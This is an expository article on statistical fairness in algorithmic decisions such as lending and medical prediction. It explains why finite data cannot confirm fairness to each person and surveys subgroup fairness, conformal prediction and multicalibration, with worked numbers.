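One option is the randomness of the decision itself. In *Fairness in Learning* (2016), Joseph, Kearns and colleagues imagine a lender that sees one applicant from each of several populations in every round, lends to one of them and observes the payoff. At first it doesn't know how profiles relate to repayment. An applicant's quality is the expected payoff from lending to them. The lender is fair if, with high probability, the following holds for every pair of applicants in every round:

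P(choose i) > P(choose j) only if quality of i > quality of j.

A worse applicant therefore never has a better chance than a better one, and two equally good applicants have equal chances.

Kearns and colleagues, in their work on fairness gerrymandering, restate this for a lender that only approves or refuses loans. Everyone who would repay counts as equally qualified, as does everyone who would default. The condition then requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups of one, and a higher chance of approval for people who would repay than for people who would default. These rates come entirely from the classifier's randomness.

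The restated definition applies to actual people instead of profiles, so a rule can satisfy one version and fail the other. The lender with 2,000 applicants satisfies the original definition if its scores are correct, because it prefers applicants with an 80% chance of repaying to those with a 30% chance. It fails the restated one because it refuses 300 people who would repay and approves 200 who would default. The lender that approves homeowners fails both, because homeowners and other applicants repay at the same rate and it has no reason to prefer either.

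A lender that knows every applicant's quality can satisfy the original condition by lending to the best one. The condition slows the lender down while it is still learning, because it has to give two applicants equal chances until the data show which is better. In the simplest case, with k categories of applicants, an ordinary learner begins to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, and a fair one after a number proportional to k³, so doubling the number of categories doubles the first number and multiplies the second by eight. If repayment depends on an unknown combination of yes-or-no facts, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past defaults, the number of rounds a fair learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

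Lotteries used to satisfy group definitions can also give individuals very unequal chances. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examine a common method that equalises error rates by race by drawing lots among applicants whose scores fall between two cut-offs. In their credit example, white applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the second is 6.6 times more likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance, but no white applicant does. Small and colleagues replace the sudden changes in probability with continuous curves, so that a slightly lower score can't cause a large drop in someone's chances.

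*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) makes the more basic objection to such lotteries that if a lender equalises errors by randomising decisions about the group it predicts best, that group does worse and the other gains nothing, so neither has a reason to want the change. The high scorers whom the lender turned down at random in order to equalise accuracy could make the same complaint.

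A person's rate can also be an average over many decisions. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) propose this in *Average Individual Fairness*, noting that internet users see many targeted advertisements and that New York pupils apply to many schools. Let x be a person, f a task drawn at random from some collection of tasks, and h the classifier for that task. Then

error(x) = average over tasks of P(h(x) ≠ f(x)).

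The lender or platform satisfies the definition if some common error rate γ exists such that

P(|error(x) − γ| > α) ≤ β,

which means that all but a small share β of people have error rates within α of γ. If a second decision about the four applicants were right for B and C and wrong for A and D, everyone would have an error rate of 50% and the condition would hold exactly. Perfect prediction is unnecessary, and so are assumptions about how outcomes relate to profiles. A solution always exists, because random guessing gives everyone an error rate of 50%, and the proposed algorithm searches for a more accurate one.

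Researchers tested the algorithm on 200 US communities, which stood in for people, and 50 yes-or-no prediction tasks made from census variables. As they tightened the fairness condition, the communities' error rates moved closer together and the average error rose. The algorithm did considerably better than mixing an ordinary model's predictions with random guesses. On 200 new communities and 25 new tasks, error and unfairness were both higher, but models that were fairer in training were still fairer. The experiment shows that the algorithm can work, but it is weak evidence about decisions on real people. The researchers also acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees are too loose to be meaningful for a dataset this small.

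The definition suits advertisements better than mortgages because estimating one person's error rate takes many decisions. Even with 50 decisions and a true error rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and most people apply for far fewer than 50 mortgages. Pooling different kinds of decision provides more data but treats all mistakes alike. Someone who is wrongly refused a mortgage but sees nine suitable advertisements has an error rate of 10%, the same as someone who rightly gets the mortgage but sees one unsuitable advertisement among nine.

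When the same people appear repeatedly, guaranteeing fairness to each person can also protect groups. *What's in a Query* (2025) studies search rankings and averages each person's treatment over many queries. It proves that, for a certain class of measures, the worst unfairness to any group is no greater than the worst unfairness to any individual.

The remaining option is to average over other people with the same profile, which means measuring a group again. The lender was right about A and wrong about C, the other homeowner, so A's accuracy would be 50%. If the lender recorded one more fact that distinguished A from C, A's accuracy would rise to 100% without any change in the decision.

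### Inequality between groups and within them

All these definitions ask whether people's rates are equal. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measure how unequal they are, using a family of indices called generalized entropy that economists apply to incomes. Each person receives a benefit b. To measure inequality in accuracy, b is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. For n people with an average benefit of μ, the version that Speicher and colleagues use in their experiments is

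(1/2n) × Σ[(b/μ)² − 1].

The index equals half the variance of the benefits divided by μ², so it is zero when everyone has the same benefit. It is the exact sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. To find the between-group part, an auditor replaces each person's benefit with their group's average and recalculates the index. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. For the lender that approves A and C, the results are as follows.

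| Groups | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B; C and D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C; B and D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and D; B and C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Four groups of one | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The between-group part treats the members of a group as if they all had the same benefit. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* that many group definitions implicitly make this assumption, and that the between-group part can be zero while people within a group fare very differently. When every group is a single person, there is no inequality within groups, so the between-group part is the whole index. The total stays the same because it doesn't depend on how people are grouped. Speicher and colleagues call this total "individual unfairness", where "individual" refers to the one-person limit, not to the idea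 that similar people should be treated similarly.

They prove that dividing groups by a further attribute never reduces the between-group part of inequality. On records of 5,786 criminal defendants, total inequality for one model reached nearly 0.6 as they varied its cut-off, but the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded about 0.01. The between-group share rose as they divided the defendants into more groups by race, gender and age. They also tested a method that reduces the gap in false negative rates between white defendants and others. It increased inequality among the white defendants and, at some settings, total inequality.

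A rising between-group share doesn't show that the attributes matter, however. If an auditor divides n people into G groups at random, this version of the index has an expected between-group share of

(G − 1)/(n − 1).

The four applicants can be paired in three ways, with 0, 0 and 100% of the inequality lying between groups. The average is one third, which matches the formula. If an auditor sorted 2,000 applicants into 1,000 random pairs, about half of the inequality would appear to lie between groups, and with 2,000 groups of one, all of it would.

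The total also depends on how the auditor values each result. For their main measure, Speicher and colleagues set the benefit at 2 for someone wrongly approved, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for someone wrongly refused. Suppose 100 applicants have the same profile and ten of them would repay. If the lender refuses everyone, ten people get 0 and 90 get 1, and the index is 0.056. If it approves everyone, ten get 1 and 90 get 2. The spread is the same but the average is higher, so the index falls to 0.012. By this measure approving everyone is fairer, although the lender is right about only ten people instead of 90. Speicher and colleagues show that the fairest classifier can be arbitrarily less accurate than the most accurate one.

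An auditor must also decide whether a benefit is the chance of a correct decision or the actual result. If the lender flips a coin for each of the four applicants, everyone has a 50% chance of a correct decision, so the inequality in those chances is zero. But there is a seven in eight chance that the lender will be right about some applicants and wrong about others, and the index calculated from the actual decisions will then be above zero.

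## Why can finite data not confirm fairness to each person?

A borrower's single outcome can't show whether a score of 50% was right, and detailed records rarely contain other borrowers with the same profile to average over. Two imaginary populations illustrate the problem.

### Two worlds with the same data

A lender predicts a 50% chance of default for every applicant. In world A, each loan's outcome is a coin flip, so the prediction is exactly right. In world B, a separate coin flip for each possible profile decided, long before anyone applied, whether people with that profile always default or never do. About half the profiles fall on each side, and the lender's prediction is wrong by 50 percentage points for everyone.

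An auditor has the records of 1,000 past borrowers, no two of whom share a profile, and wants to know which of two worlds produced them. In world A, a new coin flip decides each borrower's outcome. In world B, an earlier coin flip fixed the outcome for each profile. Because each profile appears only once, the records are 1,000 independent coin flips in both worlds, and no analysis of them can favour one world over the other. A test that passes the lender's score 95% of the time in world A, where the score is perfect, therefore also passes it 95% of the time in world B.

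Only repeated profiles could help. Two people with the same profile have different outcomes half the time in world A and never in world B, so a single mismatch would rule out world B. But 30 yes-or-no features allow 2^30 profiles, or about 1.07 billion, while 1,000 people form only 499,500 pairs. If all profiles are equally likely, the chance that any two people match is about

499,500 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.05%.

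Comparing groups doesn't help the auditor tell the two worlds apart. If the auditor picks a large group without knowing the old coin flips, about half its members default in either world, so the score looks calibrated for men, for women and for every intersectional group big enough to measure. But in world B, unlike in world A, half the applicants are certain to repay and get the same score as people who are certain to default.

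The argument affects every fairness definition that refers to outcomes. If the lender approves everyone, equal accuracy holds in world A, where each profile has a 50% error rate, but fails in world B, where the error rate is zero for half the profiles and 100% for the rest. The argument does not affect statistical parity, which does not refer to outcomes. An auditor who can run the lender's model on any profile can compare chances of approval without waiting to see who repays.

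Data can still prove a score wrong. If 80% of a large group defaults, a score of 50% can't be right for all of its members. But it is difficult to confirm that a score is right for each member, and proving that the lender is in world B is difficult for the same reason.

### How precise can an estimate for one person be?

A lender might settle for a range instead of an exact figure for each applicant's chance of default. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, works out how narrow that range can be if it must be distribution-free, meaning valid for any population, with no assumption about how outcomes relate to features. The theorem assumes that profiles never repeat. The range only has to contain the true chance for 90% of new applicants on average, so the method may fail completely for one applicant in ten. Even so, if everyone's chance of default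 is 50%, the range must average at least 90 percentage points wide, however much data the lender has.

The proof extends the two-worlds argument. Between worlds A and B lie many others, in which a coin flip gives each profile a chance of either 50 − s or 50 + s, for some s between 0 and 50. The outcomes look like fair coin flips in all of them. A method therefore produces ranges in the same way in every one of these worlds, and those ranges have to be valid in each. If f(v) is the probability that the range includes the value v, then for every s

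[f(50 − s) + f(50 + s)] / 2 ≥ 90%.

As s runs from 0 to 50, these pairs cover the whole scale from 0 to 100. The range must therefore include at least 90% of the scale on average. A method that ignores the data does just as well by reporting "0 to 100%" nine times out of ten and an empty range otherwise.

The minimum width falls when chances are close to 0 or 100%. If everyone has a 10% chance of default, the minimum is 50 points. The example lender has 2,000 applicants, half of whom score 80% and half 30%. If both scores are exactly right and no profile repeats, Barber's formula gives a minimum of 75 points.

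Real profiles do sometimes repeat, and Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, ask how often they need to. The answer depends on whether the number of profiles, M, is larger or smaller than the square of the number of people, n. If M is far above n², no distribution-free method gives ranges that shrink towards zero. If M is far below n², the ranges can shrink, and the best possible width is proportional to

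M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

For 30 equally likely yes-or-no features, the dividing line is at about 33,000 people. Pairs of people with identical features also start to appear at around this sample size, where the chance of at least one such pair is about 39%. Each extra feature raises the line by about 40%, so it reaches about a million people with 40 features and 8.6 billion, more than the world's population, with 66.

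Lee and Barber also give a method that works when some profiles appear in the data more than once. It starts with any model's guess for each profile, then uses the repeated profiles to measure how far the guesses are from the truth on average. Poor guesses make the ranges wider but not invalid. The ranges can be useful even when most profiles never appear in the data.

This gives an individual limited reassurance, because the method guarantees only that the range is right for, say, 90% of new applicants. The margin of error is the same for everyone, except where it runs into 0 or 100%. Real populations are also concentrated in common profiles, so the effective number of profiles is much smaller than the number of possible combinations. This helps the method because the guarantee can hold even if the range is wrong for a small share of people with rare profiles. These people's groups are already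 too small for an ordinary audit to measure.

### Protecting every group above a minimum size

Split conformal prediction is a standard way to attach a margin of error to a numerical prediction, such as how far a patient's blood pressure will fall on a drug. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the method in detail. The developer fits a model to half of the records and calculates its errors on the other half. For 95% coverage, the margin is roughly the size of error that only 5% of those records exceed. If new patients come from the same population as the old ones, the resulting intervals contain the outcome at least 95% of the time on average, however bad the model is.

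Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why that average might not reassure a patient. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach that average if they were right often enough for older patients. Earlier proofs had already shown that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, guaranteeing 95% coverage for every profile would require intervals that are infinitely long on average wherever profiles don't repeat.

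The paper therefore tests a compromise, which is to require 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least some minimum share of the population. If the minimum share is 10%, a crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one group with a 10% share, they affect only 5% of that group, so it still gets 95% coverage. The main theorem shows that when profiles never repeat, no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this.

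The reason is that "every group" includes groups that nobody could have named in advance. When every profile is unique, the profiles of the 10% of patients with the most extreme outcomes also define a group, and the intervals must be right for 95% of its members too. Kearns and colleagues met a similar obstacle with the group of exactly those people a classifier got wrong.

As the minimum share falls, the compromise requires wider margins and more records. The margins in the table below assume that prediction errors follow a normal distribution, and the last column gives the fewest records that split conformal prediction needs to set a finite margin.

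| Smallest protected share | Overall coverage needed | Margin, in standard deviations | Records needed to set the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.0 | 19 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 2.8 | 199 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 3.5 | 1,999 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 4.1 | 19,999 |

With normal errors, the margin grows slowly, and a developer might well accept it for groups that make up 1% of the population. The number of records needed is a more serious constraint. The method needs about 20 × N records to protect a group that makes up 1/N of the population, so protecting single people would take about 20 times as many records as there are people. As the group's share approaches zero, the required coverage approaches 100%, and if outcomes have no known limits, only an infinite interval can guarantee 100% coverage.

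Barber and colleagues find that useful intervals are possible for restricted lists of groups, such as age bands or the patients most similar to a given patient, if the list is simple enough for the sample size. But then the developer has to choose which groups deserve protection, and a person whose problem doesn't match any of them gets no specific guarantee.

### What random forecasts can and can't rescue

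Individual calibration is a demanding version of the same idea for forecasts of a number. It requires the forecast chances to be evenly spread for every profile. A forecaster that uses no randomness can meet this requirement only by giving exactly the right distribution of outcomes for every profile.

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* proves that no test can confirm from a finite dataset that a forecaster is individually calibrated, again assuming that profiles never repeat. If a test sometimes passes a forecaster, there is another population in which the forecaster passes at least as often but is badly miscalibrated for practically everyone. "Badly" means an error of at least a quarter, measured as the average distance from an even spread. This figure comes from populations like world B, where each profile has one fixed outcome. A profile's forecast chance is then a single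 number instead of an even spread, and the closest single number, 50%, is exactly a quarter away. No training method can guarantee an individually calibrated forecaster either, because such a guarantee would itself be a test.

A developer can verify more about a model if its forecasts are randomized. For each person, the computer draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and gives it to the model along with the profile. The model must produce a forecast in which the chance of an outcome at or below the actual one is close to r. One outcome per person is enough to check this, because the auditor knows each r. With 1,000 new records, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no more than about 4 percentage points above the observed one. A model that rarely fails this check is close to individually calibrated for most people.

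The check is stricter than individual calibration itself and makes forecasts less precise. If people with the same profile have very different outcomes, the model can pass only by making vague forecasts, so the method is most useful when a profile almost determines the outcome. In an experiment on crime rates in US communities, giving more weight to individual calibration made forecasts better calibrated for the worst-treated fifth of the test data but less precise. An ordinary correction applied after training improved calibration on average but did little for the worst-treated group. The method also works only for numerical outcomes, not yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone repays a loan.

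*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* acknowledges that individual calibration means less for a randomised forecaster than for a fixed one. A fixed model might always underestimate a certain applicant's income, while a randomised one sometimes guesses too low and sometimes too high. Averaging the randomised forecasts for that applicant destroys the calibration guarantee. Randomness removes a consistent bias against the applicant, which has some value to someone who applies many times, but someone who applies once gets a single forecast that may be too low.

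More recently, researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that finite data can support. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate, which is how often an interval fails to contain the outcome, as varying from person to person. They mainly limit its root mean square, which counts large miss rates more heavily than the average does. If nine people in ten have a 5% miss rate and the tenth has a 50% miss rate, the average is 9.5% but the root mean square is 16.5%. A 10% limit on the average would allow a fifth of people to have a 50% miss rate, while a 10% limit on the root mean square would allow only 4%.

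Their method guarantees such a limit exactly, for any population and any sample size. It uses a smoothed miss rate, such as an average over people with nearby profiles, because using each person's own rate would bring back the impossibility. Someone whose outcomes differ from their neighbours' could still get a useless interval, and the limit doesn't show who the 4% are. Other methods that Lee and Ren review weaken the guarantee in similar ways, for instance by guaranteeing coverage within a few broad bins or for a randomly altered copy of the person's profile.

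### Does using personal data help every group?

Developers often include sex, age or HIV status in medical models, hoping to improve predictions. People who disclose such facts might reasonably expect to benefit. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, studied clinical prediction tasks and found that personalised models often do not benefit every group that supplies its data. The shortage of data that makes fairness hard to check also makes it hard to check whether each group benefits.

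In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) calculate when such a check becomes impossible. They compare a personalised model with a generic one that lacks the group attributes, and define the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain in accuracy for any group. On the Adult census data, adding sex, race and immigration status cut the overall error rate from 19.5% to 19.3%. But for non-white men classed as resident in the data, the error rate rose from 21.6% to 24.4%.

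The auditor has to decide between two possibilities. Either the personalised model makes predictions worse for at least one group, or it improves accuracy for every group by at least ε. The auditor can go wrong by approving a harmful model or by rejecting a beneficial one. With k yes-or-no attributes there are d = 2^k groups, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that each has the same number of people, m. For any test, some pair of populations makes the error at least

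1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d.

If we have one record for each of 8 billion people and want to detect a gain of 1 percentage point, the bound is 13% with 18 attributes and 97% with 19. The recalculated bounds for several cases are below.

| Records | Attributes | People per group | Lower bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 18 | 30,518 | 13% |
| 8 billion | 19 | 15,259 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 6,250 | None |
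| 50,000 | 4 | 3,125 | 53% |
| 50,000 | 7 | 391 | 90% |

The jump at 19 attributes is sudden because each added attribute halves the group size m, which is in the exponent. The 19th attribute reduces the term (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) from 447 to its square root, 21, while √d grows by only 41%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat any error above 50% as too unreliable, which limits a dataset of 50,000 people to three attributes. They note that many algorithms used in medicine exceed these limits.

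The 97% makes sense only as a bound on the sum of the test's two error rates. It can't be a bound on their average, because a test that always gives the same answer has error rates of 0 and 100%, which average 50%. But they compare 50% with a coin toss, which would be right only for the average. If the sum is at least 97%, the average is at least 48.5%, which is still almost as bad as tossing a coin.

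Monteiro Paes and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that each group should contain more people than there are groups. With 50,000 records, this rule would allow seven attributes, since each of the 128 groups would have 391 people, but their bound puts the error there at 90%. With 8 billion records, the rule allows only 16 attributes, fewer than the bound does. The two differ because the rule doesn't account for the size of the gain. Keeping the bound below 50% requires about 1,730 people per group for every attribute beyond the first two if the gain is 1 point, but only about 70 if it is 5 points.

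A test within these limits can still be unreliable. With two attributes and no data, the formula gives a bound of 50%, although the two error rates of any test would add up to at least 100%. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter bound on the average of the two error rates. For 8 billion people and a 1-point gain, this bound jumps from 6% at 16 attributes to 49% at 17. If the average error is capped at 25%, equivalent to the earlier threshold, 50,000 records support one attribute instead of three. For the example lender's 2,000 applicants, divided only into men and women, no test could guarantee an average error below 44%.

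Cornelis and colleagues apply their method to 13,337 intensive care patients. A model that predicted whether a stay would exceed three days became slightly more accurate overall when the researchers added age and race. Accuracy rose by about half a point for white patients but fell by 0.3 points for older non-white patients and 2.2 points for younger ones. With a minimum gain of 0.2 points, the bound on the error of any test exceeded 40%, so the data couldn't establish whether every group benefits. When a model predicted the length of the stay in days instead, all four groups appeared to gain, and the bound fell below 5%. This smaller bound relies on an assumption about how the gains vary between patients, which the researchers chose because it fitted the data.

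### What an assumption buys

All of these limits describe the worst case. They show that every method fails on some population, but that population may look nothing like a real one. For example, the bound for yes-or-no predictions corresponds to a personalised and a generic model that disagree about every patient. With 50,000 records, the same theorem permits four attributes instead of one if the models disagree about only 10% of patients in each group.

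World B is just as strange, because two borrowers who differ in one trivial fact have completely unrelated chances. If an auditor assumes instead that similar people have similar chances, the outcomes of similar borrowers provide evidence about each borrower, and the impossibility results no longer apply.

But a mild assumption helps only a little. Suppose that a person's chance changes at a limited rate as numerical features such as income and age change. Barber gives the standard result for this case, in which the error of a good estimate is proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is now the number of features. To halve the error, a lender with one feature needs eight times as many people. With five features it needs 128 times as many, and with 30 features about 4.3 billion times as many, because hardly anyone is similar to another person on all 30.

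Lenders usually assume much more. In a common model, each fact about a borrower multiplies the odds of default by a fixed factor, regardless of the other facts. With 30 yes-or-no features, the lender then has to estimate only 31 numbers instead of a billion separate chances, and a few thousand records are enough to do that reasonably well. But the margins of error are valid only if the assumption is true, and the assumption rules out any unusual combination of facts that affects the odds in a way the individual facts don't.

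An auditor can't fully determine from the data which assumption to use. If neighbours have very different outcomes, the auditor can reject a particular claim of similarity, but failing to find such differences doesn't confirm the claim for each person. Lee and Barber point out that even the degree of smoothness, meaning how gradually chances change between similar people, must be known in advance for the narrower ranges to be valid. The auditor has to justify the assumed smoothness with knowledge from outside the dataset, such as an understanding of why people default. Mistakes are hardest to notice for borrowers with few close neighbours, because there are few other outcomes to check the estimate against.

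## Can fairness be guaranteed for many small groups without going down to single people?

The example lender is wrong about 500 of its 2,000 applicants. Those 500 people form a group with a 100% error rate. This is why Kearns and colleagues don't require fairness to every possible group. They compare requiring this to overfitting, because someone can define this group only after seeing which applicants the lender got wrong.

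Setting a minimum group size doesn't remove the problem. If a classifier is wrong about 5% of people, some group containing 5% of people has an error rate of 100%. The worst group with 10% of people contains all the mistakes and an equal number of correct decisions, so its error rate is 50%. In general,

worst error rate = overall error rate / group's share of the population,

up to a maximum of 100%. A lender that promised an error rate of at most 10% in every group with at least 1% of applicants could be wrong about only 0.1% of applicants overall. The promise therefore amounts to a demand for near-perfect accuracy, which most prediction problems don't allow.

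Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give an example of a complaint that depends on hindsight. On each of ten days, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A could object that the forecaster gave A's sunny days a much higher chance of rain than B's. But nobody could have known in advance which of A's days would be sunny. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a forecaster should be judged only on groups that someone could have identified from the data beforehand.

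### Groups that a simple rule can describe

A workable compromise, called subgroup fairness, is to choose a limited class of rules before seeing any outcomes and require group fairness for every group that one of those rules picks out. For example, "renters under 30 with a degree and no past default" is a rule that uses four facts. If a feature profile contains 30 yes-or-no facts, rules that use exactly four of them describe 438,480 overlapping groups, and each applicant belongs to 27,405 of these. If the facts are independent and each is true of half the applicants, every group contains about 6% of applicants, or 125 of the lender's 2,000.

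The amount of data an auditor needs depends on how flexible the rules are. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of people for whom the rules can pick out every possible subset. Rules of the form "older than t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can include or exclude any one person, but they can't pick out a 30-year-old while leaving out a 50-year-old. Rules of the form "between s and t years old" have a VC dimension of 2, because they can't pick out the youngest and oldest of three people without the one in between. If every possible group counts, the VC dimension has no limit.

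Kearns and colleagues mainly use rules that work like a points system. Each attribute adds or subtracts points, and the group consists of everyone whose total passes a cut-off. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, these rules have a VC dimension of only 19, although the attributes allow 262,144 combinations. To measure every group's gap to within ε, an auditor needs a number of records roughly proportional to

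(VC dimension of the groups + VC dimension of the classifiers) / ε².

Doubling the number of attributes therefore at most roughly doubles the data needed. This result uses the gap as Kearns and colleagues define it, multiplied by the group's share of the population, so the guarantee means little for a very small group.

### Why the worst-treated group is hard to find

An auditor with enough data still has to find the worst-treated group, and checking groups one at a time becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially equivalent to a well-known problem in machine learning.

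Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants and refuses all 100 members of some group. A rule that predicts refusal for the group's members and approval for everyone else is right about the group's 100 refusals and all 500 approvals, or 60% of applicants. If the lender had approved half the group, the same rate as for applicants overall, the rule would have been right about only 50%. So a badly treated group of reasonable size provides a rule that predicts the lender's decisions better than chance. Conversely, a simple rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group with an unusual approval rate.

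Agnostic learning is the search for the best predictor in a class, without assuming that any member is perfect. Under standard assumptions it is intractable in the worst case, even for points systems or combinations of yes-or-no attributes. So no fast method can find the unfair group in every dataset, however much data the auditor has.

Real datasets are often easier than the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues search for unfair groups with ordinary linear regression. This shortcut can miss a group, and the auditor can't tell when it has. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, use an exact search instead. Mixed-integer optimisation handles problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, in this case a 0 or 1 for whether a rule uses a given attribute. A completed search proves that no other group in the class has a larger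 weighted gap, but the time it takes can grow exponentially. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that groups with too little data still can't be evaluated reliably.

### A game between two programs

Kearns and colleagues also use the search to train fairer classifiers. They set up a game between two programs, the Learner and the Auditor, which repeat these steps:

1. The Learner chooses the classifier that best balances accuracy against fairness to the groups found so far.
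2. The Auditor averages all the classifiers chosen so far and finds the group with the largest weighted gap.
3. The Learner adds this group to its list.

The final system picks one of the Learner's classifiers at random for each decision. A fair solution always exists, because approving everyone treats all groups equally, and the purpose of the game is to find a more accurate one. One version of the method provably comes close to the best fair classifier in a manageable number of rounds, if both programs can solve their learning problems. The experiments used a simpler and faster version, which Kearns and colleagues prove only will reach that result eventually.

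Kearns and colleagues applied the method to the four datasets from their test for gerrymandering, which had three to 18 protected attributes, and again tried to equalise false positive rates. They report that it usually converged quickly and made the classifiers much fairer with a mild loss of accuracy. For the bar exam and income data, they show results for tolerances from 0 to 0.03. Because they weight gaps by group size, a tolerance of 0.03 does not protect any group with 60 or fewer low earners among the 2,021 income records.

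### How multicalibration works

Equal error rates can be the wrong goal when groups differ in risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that equalised its false positive rates across groups might have to underestimate Ashkenazi customers' risk. But the company also shouldn't base its prediction on ancestry alone.

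One alternative is multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large, specified collection. Suppose a lender gives a 50% score to everyone in a poor neighbourhood, and half of them would repay. The score is calibrated for the neighbourhood but unfair to its reliable borrowers. If a rule in the collection, such as "has held the same job for five years", picks out the half who would repay, multicalibration requires the lender to give them scores close to 100%.

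A developer can produce multicalibrated scores by correcting a model repeatedly:

1. Give everyone a score of 50%, or start with the scores of an existing model.
2. Choose a group and a narrow band of scores, and take the members of the group whose scores fall in that band.
3. Compare their average score with the share of them who repay. If the difference is greater than a tolerance α, shift all their scores by that difference.
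4. Repeat until no sufficiently large set of this kind has a difference greater than α.

Suppose 100 of the applicants who score 30% are renters under 30, and half of these renters would repay. The algorithm raises their scores to 50%. Some of these renters may also belong to another group whose scores were right before the change, such as people with past defaults. That group may now need a correction, so it isn't obvious that this process ever ends.

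It does end, because every correction reduces the model's average squared error. Let y be 1 if a person repays and 0 otherwise, and let f be the person's score. Shifting the score by Δ reduces that person's squared error by

(y − f)² − (y − f − Δ)² = 2Δ(y − f) − Δ².

The average of y − f over the set is Δ, because the algorithm chose Δ to be the average outcome minus the average score. The average reduction within the set is therefore 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². If the set makes up a share μ of the population, the error over the whole population falls by μΔ², as Roth and colleagues also prove. Correcting the 100 renters reduces the error by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002.

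The average squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0. If every corrected set has a share of at least μ and a bias greater than α, the number of corrections is therefore at most

1 / (μα²).

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the limits are as follows.

| Smallest set the algorithm corrects | Maximum number of corrections |
|---|---|
| 1% of the population | 40,000 |
| 0.01% | 4 million |
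| 0.0001% | 400 million |

In a population of a million, a set of 0.0001% is one person. These limits are somewhat pessimistic, because if everyone starts with a score of 50%, the initial squared error is 0.25 and a quarter as many corrections are enough.

A computer could perform 400 million corrections, but the developer would run out of data much earlier. Estimating a repayment rate to within α takes about 1/α² people, or 400 for a tolerance of 5 percentage points. If the set makes up a share μ of the population, the developer needs about 1/(μα²) records to find that many people in it, the same formula as before. That is 40,000 records for sets of 1% and 400 million for sets of 0.0001%. For a set of one person, the developer can observe only one outcome.

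The sets in these calculations are slices of groups, because at each step the algorithm corrects only members with similar scores. A protected group therefore has to be larger than the smallest set the algorithm corrects. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' definition also lets a share α of each group's members fall outside the guarantee, mainly because their slices are too small to measure. If α is 5%, one member in 20 of every group could fall outside it.

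Using the same records for every correction could also lead the algorithm to correct patterns that exist only by chance in those records, because each correction affects which sets it examines next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by adding a little random noise when the algorithm consults the data, a technique from privacy research. Finding the next biased set is as hard as agnostic learning, so multicalibration has the same worst-case computing problem as an audit of error rates.

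Multicalibration has an advantage over equal error rates, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make any model multicalibrated without noticeably increasing its error. But the method only makes scores match outcomes. If past discrimination has lowered incomes in a neighbourhood, and people there default more often as a result, accurate scores will reflect the higher default rate.

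### How much data does multicalibration need?

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, calculate how many records an auditor needs to check a model. To measure the bias of every sufficiently large slice to within ε, the number is proportional to

log(number of groups, and other terms) / (ε² × group's share × slice's share of the group).

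The amount of data needed depends much less on the number of groups than on their size. For a single fixed model with score bands 10 points wide and 95% confidence, the bound from Shabat and colleagues requires only about 2.8 times as much data for the 438,480 four-fact groups as for one group. If the groups are ten times smaller, it requires ten times as much. They also prove that no auditor can avoid this dependence on group size.

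Building a multicalibrated model can take more data than checking one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how much more, apart from logarithmic factors. For each group, it adds up the bias at every score, weighted by the number of people affected, and it takes the largest total as the model's error. Ordinary calibration to within ε takes about 1/ε² records, because a developer can give everyone the average repayment rate. Multicalibration takes about 1/ε³, so halving the error requires eight times as much data instead of four.

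This extra data is needed even in a simple problem where the chance of the outcome rises steadily with one feature, and randomising the scores doesn't avoid this. The extra data is needed only if the number of groups grows as the tolerance shrinks, though slow growth is enough. With a fixed list of groups, the developer can sort people by exactly which groups they belong to and give each category its average outcome, which brings the data requirement back to about 1/ε². But 20 overlapping groups can create more than a million categories, most of them too small to measure in an ordinary dataset.

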